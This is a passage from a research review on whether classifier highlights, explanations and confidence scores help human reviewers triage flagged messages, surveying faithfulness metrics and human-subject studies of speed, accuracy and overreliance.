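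Passing a test with planted words would not prove that the tool is faithful on real messages. A planted word decides the label by itself or with one other word, while the pumps flag needed three features of different strengths. Real patterns may also be too abstract to mark. Bastings and colleagues used one training run for each classifier and only English texts with two possible labels. But the kind of fault they planted does occur. They cite earlier studies in which BERT learned to largely ignore a film review's text when the review contained a rating such as "7 / 10".

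### What sufficiency leaves out

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested whether sufficiency can identify useful evidence. They trained four small language models to direct their attention to passages that people had marked in six datasets. If sufficiency measures how informative a passage is, the passages with the best sufficiency scores should have helped the models most.

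For two of the four models, BERT and GPT-Neo, texts with the worst sufficiency were much more likely to get the right label than those with the best. In the task where training on the passages helped BERT most, the gap between the worst and best tenths was 62 percentage points for BERT and 75 for GPT-Neo, but only 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT. Part of the gap may come from how sufficiency is calculated. Kamp and colleagues seem to measure how far the probability of the correct label falls when the model gets only the passage. That probability is already low when a model misclassifies the full text, so it has less room to fall.

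They conclude that sufficiency mostly reflects the effect of the surrounding text, and suggest calling it "contextual impact". Suppose the pumps message also contains the word "irrigation", with a weight of −0.7. The full message now scores 0.82, while "change the papers" alone still scores 0.35. The highlight's sufficiency improves from 0.55 to 0.46, even though the phrase is the same and the highlight now omits a reason to doubt the flag.

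Metzner and colleagues also found sufficiency unreliable for choosing training material. They dropped the marked passages with the worst sufficiency scores before adding the rest to the training data. Their better model was equally accurate whether they dropped none, about 2,500 or about 15,700. Both studies examined whether a model can learn from passages marked by people. They are a good reason not to treat sufficiency as a general measure of quality, though it may still be useful for checking a machine's highlights.

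### When experts reject the highlights

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, compared automatic measures with a lawyer's judgment. They trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in a case, and it reached an F1 score of 0.77. They then highlighted passages using a version of the mask optimisation described earlier and a second method, ISR, which tries several attribution methods and passage lengths on each document and keeps the passages whose removal changes the output most.

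One legal expert marked the facts that supported a violation in ten cases. A second expert, working only from the extracted passages, judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were sufficient to conclude that there had been one. In the table, both measures are normalised so that higher is better:

| Highlights | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Cases where the passages were neither supportive nor sufficient |
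|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | Not judged |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| Mask optimisation | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 of 10 |

Mask optimisation produced 168 passages, many of them broken fragments such as "stated that, based" or a string of case numbers. The first expert had chosen 91 passages, which were whole paragraphs or long parts of them. Mask optimisation selected more text overall, but the second expert found the first expert's selection far more sufficient.

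The study covers only ten cases, and one person judged the passages. That person saw them without the surrounding text, which made the task harder than a triage reviewer's, since a reviewer can read the rest of the message. Still, fragments this incoherent would be of little use to anyone in a hurry. Namazov and colleagues also tried replacing the second expert with language models, but the best agreement was only fair, and that estimate was very uncertain because there were so few cases.

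The expert's verdict does not settle whether the highlights were unfaithful, because a bad highlight can come from a bad highlighting method or be an accurate report of a bad classifier. If the classifier had learned to associate certain dates or section numbers with violations, a faithful highlight would mark them, and a lawyer would rightly find them unconvincing. With an F1 score of 0.77, the classifier could well have learned such associations. A less worrying possibility is that the method found the right place but drew the boundaries badly, since the expert noticed that some highlights cut off important terms just before or after the marked words.

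The high scores for mask optimisation seem to suggest that the classifier depended on the fragments, but the method optimises almost the same quantities that the test measures. It also fills the gaps with padding, which may push the classifier into unusual behaviour. Even random highlights had a comprehensiveness of 0.45, so either the evidence was spread throughout the documents or the gaps themselves disturbed the classifier. When Namazov and colleagues used the retraining test instead, ISR did better than mask optimisation, and plain attention weights did better than either. Because the automatic measures disagree so much, the study cannot establish how much of the fault lies with the classifier.

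Researchers can test this better by replacing the disputed text with something equally natural. If a highlight marks a date, they can substitute another plausible date and run the classifier again. If the prediction changes, the classifier was using the date, and the lawyer's complaint is about the classifier rather than the highlight. If it doesn't change, the highlight is more likely to be wrong, although the classifier might have enough other evidence to reach the same result.

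In the pumps message, replacing the sender's domain with an ordinary one would remove the flag, so a tool that highlighted the domain would be correct, even if an analyst objected that a domain is not evidence of anything. Hiding the highlight would make the classifier's dependence on the domain harder to notice.

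## Do highlights make reviewers faster and more accurate?

A highlight can accurately mark what the classifier used without helping the person reading the message. To find out whether highlights help, researchers give people documents with and without them, then compare how long people take and how often they are right. Many researchers also ask which version people prefer. One version often does better on some of these measures and worse on others, so an agency needs results for speed, accuracy and preference.

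The two public experiments closest to intelligence work come from American government laboratories. One tested staff who decide whether documents are classified, and the other used a simulated attack warning.

### Deciding whether a document is classified

Technical experts called derivative classifiers compare documents with a classification guide to decide how secret the documents are. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (2023), Stites, Howell and Baxley tested 14 of these experts for Sandia National Laboratories. Each expert read 24 excerpts about one weapon system, each about ten lines long. Sixteen of the excerpts were classified. Half of the 24 came with a correct suggestion, a quarter with a wrong one and a quarter with none.

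The suggestions imitated two algorithms, a machine-learning model and a model that applied rules from the guide. For the machine-learning model, the screen showed a label, a score and a list of key terms, and highlighted those terms in the excerpt. For the rule-based model, it showed the relevant rules and highlighted the matching terms, but it showed neither when the model labelled an excerpt "unclassified".

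Correct suggestions made the experts better at telling classified from unclassified excerpts, and wrong ones made them worse. The most serious error was calling a classified excerpt "unclassified". When the machine-learning model made this error, the experts' accuracy was 25% lower than with no suggestion. This figure is relative (a baseline of 80%, for example, would have fallen to 60%) because the laboratory withheld the actual accuracy for security reasons. When the rule-based model made the same error, without highlights, accuracy did not fall significantly. Stites and colleagues conclude that people were more likely to accept a wrong suggestion when it came with more information.

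The highlights may have been responsible, but the experiment cannot show that they were. The two displays also differed in the score, the list of terms and the algorithm, and nobody saw the machine-learning model's label without its highlights. The evidence for the 25% fall is also weak. The design implies that each expert saw only about two classified excerpts with this kind of wrong label, which makes 28 decisions in all. The researchers compared six kinds of suggestion with the baseline, and only this one differed significantly. Its test result corresponds to a p-value of about 0.017. Multiplying by six, the simplest correction for making six comparisons, gives about 0.10, which is above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

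The researchers created the wrong suggestions themselves and kept the same highlighted terms as in the correct ones. The experts who missed a classified excerpt therefore presumably had the sensitive terms highlighted for them. They may have assumed that the model had already processed those terms and rated them harmless. A reviewer might make the same assumption about the pumps message if the screen highlighted "Change the papers" next to the label "not relevant".

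In a second experiment, seven participants read full documents of between 1 and 113 pages, with suggestions from the rule-based model only. They could click on a rule's annotation to jump to the text that had triggered it. These are the results for classified documents, compared with documents that had no suggestion:

| Suggestion | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
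| Correct | +100% | +43% to +157% | −42% |
| Wrong | +14% | −85% to +113% | −10% |

The times include only documents that people classified correctly. A saving of 42% is plausible even though correct suggestions saved no time on the ten-line excerpts, because a link to the right page helps much more in a 100-page document. But the researchers did not run significance tests because there were so few participants. A correct suggestion gave people the answer as well as the place to look, so the highlights may have contributed little to the doubling of accuracy.

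Neither experiment gives much reason to rely on reviewers noticing their own mistakes. In the second, people were more confident when they accepted a wrong "unclassified" suggestion than when they correctly rejected one. False alarms also slowed the experts in the first experiment, who took longer to clear an unclassified excerpt when the software had called it classified. If the same is true of flagged messages, reviewers will spend longer on a falsely flagged message than on an ordinary one.

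### Finding an attack plot

*Human Interaction with the Output of Information Extraction Systems*, by Zaroukian, Caylor and colleagues, describes Army Research Laboratory experiments in which crowdworkers received sets of 68 short sentences about an imaginary planned attack. The workers had to deduce the attacker, target, place and time, and chose their answers from seven menus.

In the first experiment, 100 people each solved one puzzle in plain text and another with automatic markup. The software put brackets and labels around names and events, and gave more detail when the reader pointed at them. Many participants found the brackets distracting, so for the second experiment the researchers marked the text by hand, using background colours. They coloured every phrase that could answer one of the questions, such as every country name as a possible place. They recruited 200 people and excluded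 those who finished a puzzle in under two minutes, which left 149 for the analysis. Everyone practised with both versions, then used only one for the test.

| Measure | Plain text | Automatic markup | Plain text | Hand-made markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median correct answers, out of 7 | 5 | 4.5 | 6 | 6 |
| Median time, in minutes | 6.19 | 6.83 | 5.73 | 6.38 |
| People who preferred it | 66 | 30 | 35 | 89 |

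Automatic markup made people significantly slower and less accurate, and most disliked it. Hand-made markup did not significantly change their speed or accuracy, but people preferred it by more than two to one.

These experiments highlighted names, places and events rather than a classifier's reasons, so we can't infer much from them about whether highlighting the evidence for a flag would help. They do suggest that marking every name is a poor substitute. People had to combine sentences and rule out suspects to solve the puzzle, and colouring all the suspects' names doesn't help with that. Zaroukian and colleagues also warn that crowdworkers' results do not necessarily predict those of intelligence analysts.

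### When do highlights save time?

*Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, 2019) reports much larger experiments in which crowdworkers sorted research abstracts and product reviews. The highlights were passages that other workers had marked as reasons for a decision, and two of the researchers graded how useful they were. In one demanding version, workers saw six long abstracts per page and decided whether each described technology for online social contact. Useful highlights on 83% of the abstracts cut median decision time by 44%, while median accuracy stayed at 67%.

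Some of that saving may come from differences between the workers who stayed in each group. Many workers gave up on the first page, and only 23% of those assigned plain text took on the task, compared with 41% of those assigned highlights. Those who persisted with plain text may have been more careful and therefore slower. Another reason for caution is that the fastest group in an earlier experiment on the same question had only useless highlights, with a median of 18.5 seconds against 32.5 for plain text. Ramírez and colleagues think these workers learned to ignore the highlights and look elsewhere. That would explain why they were no slower than people with good highlights, but not why they were so much faster than people with none.

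*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence from professionals. In the study, 25 experienced moderators at Snapchat each judged 2,400 posts. One-third of the posts appeared alone, one-third with the text of the policy rule they supposedly broke, and one-third with coloured passages labelled by role, such as "target" or "dehumanizing comparison". The labelled passages saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, without a significant change in accuracy. The policy text saved no time, and most moderators looked at it only when in doubt. A 7.4% saving would cut about 13 hours from the 181 hours of reading in the earlier example.

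Two studies of classifier highlights found no time savings. In *A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2021), 200 crowdworkers used only plot summaries to check the genres that software had assigned to films. In *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2023), 30 people, most of them information science or biomedical students and graduates, checked the topics of medical abstracts. In both, the highlights shaded each sentence according to how strongly the classifier connected it with the predicted category. The medical study always showed the highlights with a confidence score.

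| Task | Seconds per item without highlights | Seconds per item with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Long abstracts, six per page (Ramírez and colleagues) | 23.4 | 13.1 |
| Long abstracts, three per page (Ramírez and colleagues) | 31.5 | 20.7 |
| Social media posts (Calabrese and colleagues) | 18.1 | 16.8 |
| Film plots (Qu and colleagues) | About 45 | About 45 |
| Medical abstracts (Qu and colleagues) | 105 | 120 |

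The figures for long abstracts are medians and the others are averages, so only comparisons within a row are reliable.

Length explains part of the pattern, since there is more to skip in a long text. But the medical abstracts took the longest to judge, and people were slower on them with highlights. Interviews afterwards suggest that speed also depended on how people used the highlights. Some participants read only the highlighted sentences, or read them first. Others made up their minds and then turned the highlights on to check their answer, which added a step. Some people also read more carefully when the confidence score was low or no sentences were highlighted.

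Highlights therefore save reviewers time when used to decide what to skip, but slow them down when used as a second opinion. An agency cannot get the full benefit of both uses. If its analysts must read every flagged message in full, it should expect a saving smaller than 44%.

How much time highlights save also depends on the question. When Ramírez and colleagues asked whether a study involved people over 60, highlights saved no significant time, because workers could already scan the abstract for an age or the words "older adults". A reviewer looking for a known telephone number would probably gain just as little.

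### When do highlights change the answer?

Good highlights seldom made people much more accurate, but bad ones could do a lot of damage. Ramírez and colleagues called a highlight bad if it could lead someone to the wrong decision. They combined the workers' answers to the question about technology and calculated F1 scores for abstracts with different kinds of highlight:

| Highlights on the abstract | F1 score |
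|---|---|
| None | 0.717 |
| Good | 0.725 to 0.744 |
| Bad | 0.178 to 0.551 |

The ranges cover groups of workers who saw different mixtures of good and bad highlights. The scores for bad highlights come from only some of the abstracts, which may have been harder, so the exact figures are uncertain. On product reviews, the least accurate group saw useful highlights on one-third of the reviews. They did worse than workers who saw no useful highlights, perhaps because it is easier to ignore a tool that is always wrong than one that is sometimes right.

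Ramírez and colleagues also tested three algorithms, which produced useful highlights for 18% to 62% of the items, depending on the algorithm and the question. None improved accuracy. Current models would probably choose better passages than these 2019 systems. But the question-answering algorithm had a fault that did not depend on the quality of the model. It looked for supporting evidence even when there was none, and sometimes found something misleading. A triage display that must highlight something in every flagged message will have the same problem with wrongly flagged messages.

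#### Explaining the model or helping with the task

A highlight can also mislead by accurately showing the reasons for a wrong prediction. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, asked 271 crowdworkers to match a summary to one of three news articles. Everyone saw a model's similarity score for each article. On the hard questions, where the articles covered the same subject, the article with the highest score was the right one only a third of the time. These are the results for those questions:

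| Highlights | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 41.7 seconds |
| Shapley values for the model's score | 35.2% | Less than with none |
| Three sentences chosen by a general summariser | 36.7% | 48.9 seconds |
| Sentences similar in meaning to those in the summary | 58.6% | 32.9 seconds |

People who saw Shapley values were faster but much less accurate. Their accuracy was about the same as if they had simply followed the model. Kim and colleagues point out that such highlights show what most influenced the model's output, so when the model is wrong, they serve to justify its mistake.

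The most successful highlights marked text that matched the summary and did not explain the model. For each sentence of the summary, the software coloured the most similar sentences in each article, using a darker shade for exact matches. The test favoured this method because the researchers had ensured a single right answer by adding to the summary a detail found only in the correct article, which a search for matching text was well suited to finding. Still, the result supports giving the reviewer two kinds of highlight. For the pumps message, one could mark text relevant to each of the agency's criteria, such as restricted goods or false papers, and the other could mark text that had raised the classifier's score. The two would need different colours so that the reviewer could tell them apart.

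#### When the model's reason is obviously wrong

The film study gives the best evidence that a model's reasons can help people correct it. Participants had to judge whether the software had labeled all of a film's genres correctly. It had got at least one genre wrong for half of the films.

| Display | Accuracy | Share of films on which people agreed with the software |
|---|---|---|
| Plot only | 57.7% | 73.3% |
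| Confidence scores | 57.7% | 74.3% |
| Highlights | 60.4% | 69.7% |
| Both | 62.2% | 71.0% |

Highlights alone did not improve accuracy significantly, but highlights with confidence scores did. The improvement came mostly from reviewers rejecting wrong predictions. For one film wrongly labelled as crime, the software put its strongest highlight on a sentence about an "insurance agent". Qu and colleagues think the word "agent" misled the classifier, and a reader could see at once that this was a bad reason for the label.

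The effect was small, however. Judging by the published figures, people with both features still accepted about 59% of the wrong predictions, compared with 66% for people who saw only the plot. A triage reviewer with the same error rate would pass on more than half of the false flags. Highlights seemed to help more with difficult genres. For period pieces, accuracy rose from 38.1% with only the plot to 51.1% with highlights, perhaps because they helped people understand what the category meant.

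The medical study shows how a reviewer can miss the same kind of mistake. Its classifier counted words without regard to context, and some participants did the same. They accepted a topic because its keywords appeared in the highlighted sentences, although those sentences described future research rather than the subject of the article. Accuracy was 63% with highlights and confidence scores and 60% without them, which was not a significant difference. Highlights therefore help a reviewer catch a bad reason only if the reviewer can recognize it as bad. "Insurance agent" is easy to recognize, but "farm equipment" in an innocent shipping message might not be.

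#### Fewer false alarms, more misses

An overall accuracy figure can hide a change in the kind of mistake people make. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, asked 480 crowdworkers to predict how many people would find a Wikipedia comment toxic. The researchers deliberately chose many comments that their model had misjudged. The highlights came from a select-then-predict model of the kind described earlier, trained to mark everything toxic. Some participants also saw the model's prediction:

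| Display | Accuracy | Toxic comments missed | False alarms | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Both | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

No display changed accuracy significantly. But highlights alone significantly increased the share of toxic comments that people missed and reduced false alarms. Carton and colleagues think people concentrated on the marked words and overlooked toxic language elsewhere. Their model also tended to leave a comment unmarked if it seemed harmless, and people were less inclined to question a lack of marks than marked words.

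In triage, a message with no highlights would seldom reach a reviewer, so the main danger is an unmarked sentence in a flagged message. If the display marked only "pumps" and "farm", a reviewer might dismiss the pumps message even though the instruction to change the papers was visible. An agency that cares more about missed threats than wasted reading time should measure the two kinds of error separately.

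Highlights saved time when people also saw a prediction. The prediction alone added almost two seconds per comment, presumably because people had to compare it with their own opinion, and adding highlights removed this delay. A simple list of toxic words worked about as well as the neural network's highlights on every measure. This suggests that sophisticated highlights have little advantage over simple ones, although the researchers did not choose comments on which the two methods would differ.

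### What people prefer

People often like highlights that don't help them. In the document-matching study, most participants in every group called the highlights helpful, including the two groups that did worse than people without highlights. In the film study, highlights raised ratings of how well people understood the system from 3.9 to 5.6 on a seven-point scale, while accuracy rose by less than three percentage points. Participants in the medical study rated their confidence at 5.2 with highlights and confidence scores, compared with 3.7 without them. Eleven of the 30 said the highlights made them faster, but on average participants took 15 seconds longer.

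People's preference for markup may partly reflect their general attitude to automation. In the Army's second experiment, trust in automation correlated with preferring markup (0.39) but barely with accuracy (0.06) or time (−0.05).

People were better judges of which version helped them in the Army's first experiment, after they had completed a full puzzle with each. Those who preferred plain text had a median of six correct answers with it and four with markup. Those who preferred markup had a median of five correct answers with it and four without, although they were slower with it. An agency that wants its analysts' opinion of a tool should probably let them do some real work with and without it first, and still measure the results.

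Reviewers' preferences are still relevant. Participants in the film study reported a lower workload with highlights, and Ramírez and colleagues' workers were more willing to take on a demanding task. That could matter to someone with a month of flagged messages to read, even if each decision takes just as long. But these experiments were too short to show whether less effort leads to better work over a month or only makes the work feel easier without reducing mistakes.

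### Practice and expertise

Most of these participants were crowdworkers on an unfamiliar task, which may have affected some of the results. Ramírez and colleagues found that workers with highlights became more accurate as they progressed, while workers with plain text did not. At Snapchat, the labelled passages made nine moderators significantly faster and three slower, and all three slower moderators had used that display first. A short experiment may therefore underestimate how much highlights can help someone who uses them every day. It may also underestimate the risk, since months of mostly correct highlights could make people less careful.

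Expertise offers some protection against bad highlights. Calabrese and colleagues deliberately put wrong explanations on 10% of the posts, and the moderators' accuracy on these did not change significantly. The moderators knew their policy well enough to recognize hate speech without the display. But wrong suggestions did affect the Sandia participants, who were also experts. One difference is that the Snapchat display always gave reasons why a post broke the rules, whereas the harmful Sandia suggestions indicated that there was nothing to find. Triage is more like Snapchat in this respect, because every flag marks an item as relevant.

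The task in the Snapchat study was much easier than triage in two other ways. People wrote the explanations, because the best published model for producing them had an F1 score of only about 53%. Also, 90% of the posts broke the rules, while only 8.3% of flagged messages are relevant in the earlier example. The moderators therefore rarely had to reject a convincing highlight, which a triage reviewer would have to do most of the time.

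Trials with professional reviewers are still rare. A recent one, *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), had clinical research coordinators extract data from trial protocols, once by hand and once by correcting a spreadsheet that a language model had filled in. The coordinators received answers rather than marked evidence, so the trial tested a different kind of help from highlighting. Experiments in which language models supply the evidence also raise the problem of how people respond to a fluent argument.

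An agency could answer much of the question by testing its own analysts. The test would need four displays, as in the study of toxic comments: the message alone, with a score, with highlights, and with both. This would separate the effect of the highlights from that of the score, which the Sandia experiments could not do. The test should use the same share of false flags as the real system, and it would have to be large. At a precision of 8.3%, 600 flagged messages contain only about 50 relevant ones. If analysts mistakenly dismissed five of those without highlights and eight with them, the difference could easily be due to chance.

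## What should reviewers see when the model may be wrong?

A reviewer could see the pumps message with only the words "Change the papers" highlighted. The screen could also show the label "export-control evasion", a written explanation of why the sender looks suspicious, or the score of 0.90. These additions may help the reviewer accept a correct flag quickly, but they may also make a wrong flag harder to reject. Several experiments since 2025 have compared such displays, counting people's mistakes separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong.

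### Evidence without a verdict

The most detailed comparison is a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which crowdworkers judged whether sentences written by the chatbot Gemini were accurate. Trained fact-checkers had already supplied the correct answers for all 1,918 sentences. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected verbatim quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers sampled it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid samples that agreed with it as the AI's confidence.

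The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual crowdworkers without AI help. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and the crowdworkers' majority vote did better. The comparison of displays covers these 280 sentences. One group had no AI help, eight groups saw different parts of the AI's output, and one saw a "debate" in which the AI argued for both possible verdicts. The groups averaged 72 people, and everyone could do their own research online.

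| Display | Accuracy on all 280 | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. Search results with quotations, labelled "evidence" in the study, were the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no significant harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, people did much worse than with no help.

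Showing people the AI's verdict did significant harm when it came with a confidence figure, but not when it appeared alone. The AI had low confidence on all 280 sentences, yet people followed it too often even when the screen showed this. The displays also included warnings in several places that the information could be misleading.

The harm from showing reasoning and verdicts is better established than the benefit of showing evidence alone. The p-value was below 0.001 for the harm and 0.023 for the overall benefit. Jain and colleagues compared nine displays with the baseline, and multiplying the benefit's p-value by nine to correct for this raises it to about 0.2.

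The benefit also faded with practice. In a later round, people without help were right about 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. On the low-confidence sentences, evidence alone no longer improved accuracy significantly, and the full display with verdicts and confidence significantly reduced it. Ramírez and colleagues' crowdworkers, by contrast, became more accurate as they worked with highlights. Experienced analysts are probably more like the practised fact-checkers than the beginners, so a short trial with new staff could make a verdict display look safer than it is.

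The quotations in this study also gave people information from the web that they would otherwise have had to find themselves, whereas a highlight marks text the reviewer already has. For the pumps message, an export licence or an earlier email about the same order would be a closer equivalent to the quotations.

### Evidence from the same document

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, ran an experiment closer to triage. They gave 162 crowdworkers 15 answers that a language model had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened species. About 30% of the answers were wrong, because the researchers had also told the model to produce plausible errors. One group could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw only a language model's explanation.

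People worked fastest with the explanations, but they accepted 86.5% of the answers when only about 70% were right. The published averages imply that they caught about 40% of the wrong answers, compared with 74% for people who saw the full article and 81% for those who saw the paragraphs. Overall accuracy did not reveal this problem because it did not differ significantly between the groups.

The explanations were biased by design. Participants were told that a different AI would check each answer, but that AI was prompted to justify the answer, though it sometimes disagreed anyway. A neutral check might have done less harm, but an agency makes the same mistake when it asks a model to "explain why this message was flagged."

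*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested highlighting more directly. In its method, Highlighted Chain of Thought, a language model marks the key facts in a question and marks them again where its step-by-step answer uses them. Sixty-three students each judged ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions, drawn from a pool in which half were wrong. Some students saw the highlights and others saw the same text without them. Those who saw highlights took about a quarter less time on average and were better at recognizing right answers, but they caught only 54.8% of the wrong answers, compared with 72.2% for those without highlights.

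In one example, a football player kicked field goals of 46, 19 and 37 yards in the last quarter. The model left the third one unmarked and answered "two", and students accepted that answer. But the study may exaggerate the effect. Students had two minutes per answer, and the researchers counted a timeout as judging the answer wrong. Timeouts were probably more common in the group without highlights, which was slower. That would have raised the group's score on wrong answers and lowered it on right ones.

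Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, found no such trade-off. Their tool helps people check the results of web agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on websites. It reopens the pages an agent relied on, with the same search filters applied and the relevant parts highlighted, and users can click on the pages and change the search. Fourteen people each checked eight results, half of them wrong, using HANSEL for four and ordinary source links for the other four. Participants were faster with HANSEL, and more accurate on both right and wrong results. But each accuracy difference was two decisions out of 28, so the study is too small to rule out a harmful effect.

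Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested written explanations with 208 crowdworkers. Each person saw eight claims, each with an AI verdict and a certainty figure, and could open two evidence documents. Half the verdicts were wrong. People then chose between using the verdict and doing more research. They used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. Explaining the verdict or the AI's uncertainty did not significantly change these choices. However, 55% to 57% of people given an explanation opened every document, compared with 83% of those without one.

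| Study | Display | Seconds per item | Accuracy on right outputs | Accuracy on wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues | Full article | 45.8 | 91% | 74% |
| | Matching paragraphs | 33.0 | 84% | 81% |
| | Explanation | 25.4 | 98% | 40% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Plain answer | 62.4 | 78.8% | 72.2% |
| | Highlighted answer | 47.3 | 84.5% | 54.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Source links | 168 | 89.3% | 60.7% |
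| | HANSEL | 130 | 96.4% | 67.9% |
| Warren and colleagues | Verdict and certainty | Not compared | 72.8% | 64.5% |
| | The same, plus explanation of verdict | Not compared | 76.1% | 60.5% |
| | The same, plus explanation of uncertainty | Not compared | 71.4% | 67.9% |

The accuracy figures for the CSIRO study are calculated from its published averages. The decision times for that study and for HANSEL include only correct decisions. In the study by Warren and colleagues, accuracy means using a correct verdict or declining to use a wrong one.

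### Why do the results differ?

Explanations did serious harm in the CSIRO study, but Warren and colleagues detected no harm in theirs. One likely reason is that Warren and colleagues' participants could click to check the evidence, while the CSIRO participants had only the explanation. Access to evidence cannot be the whole reason, because the DeepMind crowdworkers had quotations next to the reasoning and still followed wrong verdicts.

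The comparison groups also differed. Everyone in Warren and colleagues' study saw a verdict, so the study cannot show how much harm the verdict itself did. Letting participants choose to do more research may also have made them more cautious. The researchers added that option because people in early trials read the evidence and paid little attention to the AI.

Another possible reason is that some displays contain information that can expose a mistake. In one HANSEL task, the agent had searched for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit, and the user could see the wrong location on the page. In the CSIRO study, a paragraph about a project in Scotland could show that an answer placing it in Canada was wrong. Highlighted reasoning, by contrast, shows only the facts the model selected, so it leaves out any the model overlooked. The Sandia result, in which wrong suggestions seemed to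 do more harm when they came with highlights and other details, is consistent with this explanation, but none of these studies tested it directly.

The effect of a confidence figure depends on whether it helps people tell right outputs from wrong ones. Warren and colleagues' participants used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones, although the researchers had chosen the claims so that certainty was unrelated to correctness. People apparently respond to the number even when it is uninformative. In triage, a reviewer could easily mistake the classifier's score for the chance that the flag is right. If an agency shows a figure, it should be the share of similar flags that earlier reviewers confirmed.

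### The break-even point

Suppose a display raises accuracy by g percentage points where the model is right and lowers it by h points where the model is wrong. If the model is right about a share p of the items, the net change in accuracy is

p × g − (1 − p) × h

If g = h = 8 (illustrative values, not measurements), reviewers gain 6.4 points when the model is right 90% of the time. At the 8.3% precision of the opening example, they lose 6.7 points (0.083 × 8 − 0.917 × 8). Among the 10,890 flagged messages, they would recognize 72 more relevant ones but wrongly accept 799 more irrelevant ones.

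The display has no net effect when p = h / (g + h), which is 50% in this example. The table applies this formula to the results above. A negative g means the display causes a loss where the model is right, and a negative h means it produces a gain where the model is wrong.

| Comparison | g | h | Improves accuracy when the model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations against no help (Jain and colleagues) | 8.0 | −2.5 | Any share of the time |
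| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts against no help (Jain and colleagues) | 15 | 16 | More than about 53% of the time |
| Highlighted against plain answers (Nguyen and colleagues) | 5.7 | 17.4 | More than about 75% of the time |
| Explanation against full article (Irons and colleagues) | 7 | 33 | More than about 82% of the time |
| Matching paragraphs against full article (Irons and colleagues) | −7 | −7 | Less than about 50% of the time |

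Nguyen and colleagues used the same weighting to estimate that their highlights would raise overall accuracy by an average of 3.3 points, because language models were at least 80% accurate on most of the benchmarks they considered. That estimate is reasonable for those tasks, but at 8.3% precision the same figures give a loss of about 15 points.

A display that would do harm in triage can look safe in a study where the model is mostly right. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, had 66 law students check debt-collection cases against seven legal requirements. Students with an assistant that gave a verdict, an explanation and quotations from the case files were 5.3 points more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without it. The assisted students followed some of its mistakes, but it made few, because it was right 87% to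 98% of the time, depending on the requirement.

The values of g and h would probably change in triage too. In the experiments that planted errors or selected uncertain items, the model was wrong about 30% to 50% of the time, not 92%. Reviewers who learn that eleven of every twelve flags are false may stop trusting the display, which would reduce h. They may also start dismissing flags out of habit, which would reduce g and could make it negative. An agency could measure both values by testing its own analysts as described earlier.

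The formula also gives every mistake equal weight, although an agency may care more about missed threats than about false alarms. In the example with g = h = 8, the agency accepts about 11 more false flags for each additional relevant message it finds. That may be worthwhile if a second analyst checks every accepted flag, but it is much harder to justify if accepting a flag leads directly to more surveillance of the sender.

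### Remedies for overreliance

Rewarding accuracy doesn't seem to be enough to keep people from being misled by an AI's mistakes. Jain and colleagues offered some participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. Where the AI was wrong, those who saw its reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than people who were offered the same bonus but had no AI help.

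Reviewers could also decide before they see the AI's advice. Jain and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues and others as evidence that this can reduce overreliance. But highlights no longer save time if reviewers have to read the whole message before seeing them. As a compromise, the system could show the marked passages first, record the reviewer's decision, and only then reveal the explanation and score. This order fits the DeepMind results, although none of these experiments tested it. It would also let the agency count how often reviewers changed a right decision to a wrong one after seeing the explanation and score.

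Even then, the reviewer knows that the system flagged the message, which is itself a verdict. The agency could weaken that signal by mixing some unflagged messages into the queue, but reviewers would have more to read.

The evidence on showing both sides is mixed. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers, with an explanation of each, for questions where the model had low confidence. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model was right, but only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not significant. Many of these questions had more than two possible answers, so seeing two of them narrowed the choice. A reviewer deciding whether a message is relevant has only two options, so showing both would not narrow the choice.

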